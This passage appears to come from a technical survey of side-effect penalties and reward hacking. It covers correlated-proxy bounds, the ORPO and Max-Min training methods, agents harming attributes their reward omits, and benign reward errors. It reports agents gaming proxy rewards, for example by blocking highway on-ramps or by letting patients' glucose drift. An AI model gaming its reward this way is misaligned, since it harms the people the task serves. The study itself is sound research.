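The system stayed close to its targets, but this is weak evidence of how well the overseers detected flaws. A separate calculation compares the penalty with a designer who ignores the overseers and chooses randomly between the least and most thorough solutions, picking the most thorough just often enough to reach a 5% flaw rate. Random choice would solve about 13.5% of the problems, compared with 14.3% for the penalty. At a 21% flaw rate, it would solve about 18.5%, compared with 19.7% for the penalty.

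Overman and Bayati's guarantee requires only that the baseline is safe and that every other action receives some penalty. Even poor auxiliary scores can meet the second condition. Poor scores make the system give up more useful work to reach the target, but they don't invalidate the guarantee.

The experiments also used text adventure games from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which tests whether agents behave ethically while pursuing rewards. Five overseers scored actions for qualities such as honesty and fairness. In one game, a 10% target reduced the violation rate from 21.5% to 10.9%, while average reward fell from 54 to 49. In another, the violation rate fell from 30% to 8.2% and reward fell from 435 to about 332. The baseline was the action that another call to the main model judged to have the fewest ethical violations, so the system started with much more information about human values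 than a no-op provides.

A gridworld test came closer to the original AUP. An agent crossed an area inhabited by eight species, whose numbers rose and fell with the seasons. Each auxiliary reward measured harm to one species. With $\lambda$ fixed at 0.2, the agent harmed animals on 22.5% of steps and earned an average reward of 62. With an adjustable $\lambda$, it harmed animals on 22.9% of steps and earned an average of 70. The agent with the adjustable $\lambda$ could be more cautious when animals were common and explore more when they were scarce.

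These tests address the choice of $\lambda$ more than the choice of auxiliary reward. They also require someone to observe the harm after the agent acts. Overman and Bayati note that controlling an average rate is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes, the kind of event Turner hoped the own-reward penalty would prevent.

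## How closely must the primary reward track the true one?

Krakovna objected that the primary reward $R$ is usually a poor approximation of the true reward, and Turner answered that he needed $R$ only to measure power. Designers also use $R$ as evidence about what they want. They write a reward that seems to rise and fall with the true one, train an agent on it, and hope that when the agent earns more of $R$, the true reward rises too. How closely $R$ must track the true reward depends on how far the agent departs from the behaviour the designer had in mind.

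### Correlation on familiar behaviour

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from a reference policy, which is some existing way of acting, such as ordinary human driving. They call $R$ a correlated proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits:

$$r=\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{R-\bar R}{\sigma_R}\cdot\frac{R_{\text{true}}-\bar R_{\text{true}}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}}\right].$$

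Here $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy's occupancy measure, the discounted share of time it spends on each state-action pair. The bars mark averages and each $\sigma$ is a standard deviation, both under the reference policy.

Reward hacking then means that an agent trained on a correlated proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. A mediocre agent isn't reward hacking if it does at least as well as the reference. Training on the exact negative of the true reward doesn't count either, because that was never a reasonable proxy.

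One of their tests uses a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars drive among many human drivers. The true reward is the negative of total commute time, and the primary reward is average speed. When people drive, faster traffic goes with shorter commutes. But an agent trained to maximize average speed learns to block the highway on-ramps. Suppose 100 cars travel at 20 metres per second, and blocking a ramp stops ten of them while the other 90 speed up to 25. The average speed rises to 22.5, but the ten stopped drivers never finish their commutes.

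Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so such situations contributed almost nothing to $r$. In states the reference policy never visits, the two rewards can differ by any amount without changing the correlation. An agent searching for high $R$ is likely to end up in such states, because $R$ can be high there for reasons unrelated to the true reward.

### How much improvement a correlation guarantees

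Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, calculate how badly an agent could do if the true reward might be any function with a given correlation $r$. For a new policy $\pi$, they prove that

$$J(\pi,R_{\text{true}})-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R_{\text{true}})\;\ge\; r\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[R_{\text{proxy}}]-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-\big(\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[R_{\text{proxy}}]\big)^2}.$$

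$J$ is the average discounted reward per step, so the left side is the improvement in true reward over the reference policy. $R_{\text{proxy}}$ is the primary reward, rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. Its average under $\pi$ is therefore the agent's gain in primary reward, measured in standard deviations. The true reward also has a standard deviation of 1.

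The remaining term, $\chi^2$, measures how far the new policy's occupancy measure, $\mu_\pi$, is from the reference policy's:

$$\chi^2=\sum_{s,a}\frac{\big(\mu_\pi(s,a)-\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)\big)^2}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)}.$$

The $\chi^2$ divergence is 0 if the two policies behave identically and grows quickly when the agent does something that used to be rare. If the agent spends 10% of its time in a situation that used to take up 0.1%, and otherwise behaves as before, $\chi^2$ is about 9.8.

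The quantilizer that Shah preferred to equation 5 makes a convenient example, though the calculation is not from Liu and colleagues. Suppose it makes a single choice, from the top half, the top tenth or the top hundredth of the actions a person might take. If the values of $R$ follow a bell curve, the bound gives these results, in standard deviations of true reward:

| Agent picks from | Gain in $R$ | $\chi^2$ | Guaranteed change, $r=0.9$ | Guaranteed change, $r=0.3$ | $r$ needed to rule out a loss |
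|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Top half | 0.80 | 1 | 0.46 | −0.34 | 0.60 |
| Top tenth | 1.75 | 9 | 0.52 | −1.79 | 0.81 |
| Top hundredth | 2.67 | 99 | −1.78 | −8.34 | 0.96 |

A correlation of 0.9 is enough for the top tenth but not for the top hundredth. A correlation of 0.3 doesn't guarantee an improvement even for the top half. The correlation $r$ needed rises as the agent becomes more selective, so no single value is enough for every agent.

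These are worst cases. If the part of the true reward that $R$ doesn't explain is unrelated to which actions the agent selects, the true gain is $r$ times the gain in $R$, which for the top hundredth would be 0.80 even with $r=0.3$. The square-root term accounts for the possibility that the actions that score highest under $R$ are also the ones where the unexplained part is worst, as with the blocked ramps.

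The bound is positive whenever the squared gain in $R$ exceeds $(1-r^2)\chi^2$. An earlier bound by Laidlaw and colleagues is positive under the same condition, so the 2026 result certifies the same policies but gives a tighter figure for how much they could gain or lose. Both bounds require the agent to stay within situations that the reference policy sometimes visits, since the true reward could be arbitrarily low anywhere else.

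### Training agents to stay close to the reference

Both teams turned their bounds into training methods. Laidlaw and colleagues' method, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), subtracts a multiple of $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ from the primary reward. Developers of language models commonly use a different penalty, based on KL divergence, which compares the probabilities of individual actions.

That comparison can miss changes that build up over time. In one of their simulators, an agent gives insulin to diabetic patients, and its primary reward emphasizes the cost of insulin. The agent can give slightly less insulin than the reference at every step, so each action looks normal while the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Occupancy includes glucose levels, so it reflects the drift.

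The table gives the median true reward over five training runs. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands. In the pandemic task, the primary reward leaves out the political cost of lockdowns. In the language-model task, the primary reward comes from a small scoring model and the true reward from a larger one. In the tomato gridworld, the agent earns extra primary reward for standing in a sprinkler, which makes all the plants appear watered.

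| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | $\chi^2$ penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

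Without a penalty, the agent did worse than the reference policy in all five tasks, even though $R$ correlated with the true reward in each. With the occupancy penalty, it did better than the reference policy in all five. It closed about 86% of the gap between the reference policy and an agent trained on the true reward in the glucose task, but only 11% in the pandemic task.

These results are somewhat optimistic because the researchers picked the penalty weight that gave the most true reward, which a designer who doesn't have the true reward can't do.

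Liu and colleagues instead trained agents to maximize their worst-case bound, a method they call Max-Min. They tried several values of $r$ rather than measuring it, and kept the one with the best worst-case score. The next table compares Max-Min with their own runs of ORPO. The worst-case scores are in standard deviations relative to the reference policy and leave out situations that the reference policy never visited.

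| Task | $r$ chosen | True reward: reference | ORPO | Max-Min | Worst case: ORPO | Max-Min |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Traffic | 0.3 | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | 0.7 | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Glucose (thousands) | 0.9 | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 0.4 | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Language model | 0.4 | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

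Max-Min has the better worst-case score in every task, while ORPO earns more true reward in three of the five. In the pandemic task, ORPO does worse than the reference policy, which counts as reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition.

All of the worst-case scores are negative, so the bound doesn't rule out reward hacking for any of these agents, although Max-Min in fact beat the reference policy every time. A perfect optimizer of the bound would never score below 0, because it could copy the reference policy. The negative scores must come from imperfect training or imperfect estimates of $\chi^2$.

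The choice of $r$ also matters a lot. Liu and colleagues tried nine values in the tomato task. The five from 0.2 to 0.6 gave a higher true reward than the reference policy's 5.96, while the other four gave between 0.13 and 1.02.

### Distance from known behaviour and attainable reward

A distance penalty depends on how often the agent does something compared with the reference policy, whereas Equation 5 depends on whether an action leaves the agent better able to collect $R$ than idling would.

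Suppose the reference policy describes how human managers run paperclip factories, and managers often buy a second factory. An agent that does so equally often incurs no distance penalty, but equation 5 penalizes the purchase if it raises $V^*_R$. Equation 5 may not penalize an agent for stripping the wiring from its building, but the distance penalty is large because managers almost never do this. The distance penalty would be just as large for an equally unusual way of bending wire that saves steel and harms nobody.

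The distance penalty also needs a reference policy whose behaviour is acceptable, whereas equation 5 needs only a no-op. For the highly capable agents Turner had in mind, a penalty that keeps behaviour close to people's may also prevent most of the work that people can't do themselves.

Krakovna's objection to the own-reward penalty still applies when the primary reward correlates highly with the true one. $V^*_R$ is the value of the best plan for $R$, and if $R$ is average speed, that plan may involve blocking ramps. The two rewards can correlate well on ordinary driving but not on the driving that determines $V^*_R$.

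### Rare losses

A reward can also have a high correlation with the true one while ignoring a disaster. Suppose that on ordinary behaviour $R$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The true reward is the same, except that on one step in a million something irreplaceable breaks and the true reward is 100 lower. The correlation is then

$$r=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+100^2\times 10^{-6}}}\approx 0.995.$$

If the loss were 10,000 instead of 100, the correlation $r$ would fall to about 0.10. But Liu and colleagues suggest that a designer who doesn't know $r$ could estimate it from a sample of steps with known true reward, and a sample of 1,000 steps has a 99.9% chance of containing no breakage. If it contains none, the estimate would be exactly 1 for either size of loss, which would reduce the distance penalty to zero.

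A cautious designer could assume a lower $r$, and the penalty would then discourage the agent from making the breakage more common. This works only if the training system can detect the increase. Both teams estimate $\chi^2$ with a neural network that learns to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the reference policy's. Liu and colleagues found that the original ORPO code barely trained this network, and that even their better-trained version might miss rare events. The penalty is therefore least reliable for rare and irreversible losses, which side-effect penalties are supposed to prevent.

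### Attributes that the reward leaves out

The breakage in this example is an accident, but an agent can also have an incentive to reduce whatever its reward omits, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) show in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, people always prefer more of each of several attributes of the world, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. The agent's reward depends on only some of these attributes. If optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum, because otherwise the agent could give up a little more of it to gain something the reward includes.

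They illustrate this with a content recommendation system. The designer values ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true utility is the sum of these four numbers, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The reward includes only ad revenue and engagement quality.

Suppose all four start at 4 and none can go below 0. These starting values are not from the paper.

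| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Reward | True utility |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Start | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Unused resources run out | 5.83 | 4 | 11.66 | 19.66 |
| Optimization finishes | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Until the unused resources run out, diversity and well-being stay at 4, so every gain in reward raises true utility by the same amount. A designer who had seen only this behaviour would measure a correlation of 1 between reward and true utility. Once the resources run out, the reward keeps rising while true utility falls below its starting value.

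Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove a stronger result under two assumptions. The first is that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. The second is that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. Fully optimizing any incomplete reward then eventually brings true utility below any given level.

If the agent can't change the omitted attributes, the problem disappears, because any gain in a suitably chosen reward is then a gain in true utility. In the example, the system would stop at 19.66. A side-effect penalty aims to keep the agent from changing these attributes, but the own-reward penalty doesn't achieve this, since $R$ doesn't depend on diversity or well-being. A sampled-goals penalty could help if some of its goals depend on them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect it to be hard to protect a large and unknown set of attributes.

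They also consider a designer who keeps revising the reward. If the agent holds the omitted attributes fixed and the designer repeatedly chooses which attributes the agent may trade off, the process reaches the best possible state. In the example, all four attributes would end at 5, for a total of 20. This works only if the designer knows which attributes matter most at each point and the agent does not interfere with the revisions.

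Liu and colleagues' experiments include a small version of the same problem. In one variant of Max-Min, the agent knows which features the reward depends on but not how much each one matters. In the pandemic task, its worst-case score was 0.65 when the true reward could use only the features in the primary reward, and −0.17 when the true reward could also include political cost.

### When an inaccurate reward does no damage

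Some differences between the two rewards are harmless. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) sorts errors in a reward by their effect on policy-gradient training, the usual method for training language models with rewards. This training makes outputs more likely if they score above the model's current average and less likely if they score below it.

The most familiar harmful error gives a bad output a higher reward than the best one. A middling reward for a bad output can also do harm, because training can stall around that output if it scores above average and the model already produces it more often than the best output.

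An error in an output's reward is usually benign if the mistaken reward is below the model's starting average, because training makes that output less likely anyway. The exception is when the output is actually the best one. An error is also benign if the model hardly ever produces the output.

Other errors are beneficial. Suppose the best output has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8, and all the rest have $-1$. The model produces the best output 0.1% of the time and the mediocre one 10% of the time, so its average reward is about $-0.82$. In the simplest version of Shang and colleagues' model, the push towards an output is its probability times its advantage over this average. The push is $0.1\times1.62=0.16$ for the mediocre output and $0.001\times1.82=0.0018$ for the best one, or about 90 times as strong for the mediocre output. If the designer wrongly gives the mediocre output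 a reward of $-1$, training moves towards the best output instead. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best output is rare enough at the start.

They found a similar effect when they trained a small language model to satisfy two constraints at once. When satisfying each constraint earned half the reward, the model sometimes learned only the one that was easier at the start, whereas rewarding only full success could teach it both. When the model was about equally likely to satisfy either constraint at the start, both reward schemes tended to work well.

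General measures of accuracy are therefore weak guides to how well a reward will work. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models. When they modified the standard accuracy score to ignore errors likely to be benign, it usually predicted true improvement better. Even so, its correlation with that improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

Their theory covers a single choice among complete outputs, with exact gradients and a simple kind of policy. It doesn't model actions that close off later options. Their result on rare outputs also offers little protection against catastrophes. It guarantees that training on the wrong reward and training on the true one produce similar output probabilities, but only if the initial probability of the affected outputs shrinks exponentially as training gets longer. Even if the guarantee limits the total difference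 in these probabilities to 1%, a catastrophic output could still occur once in every hundred attempts.
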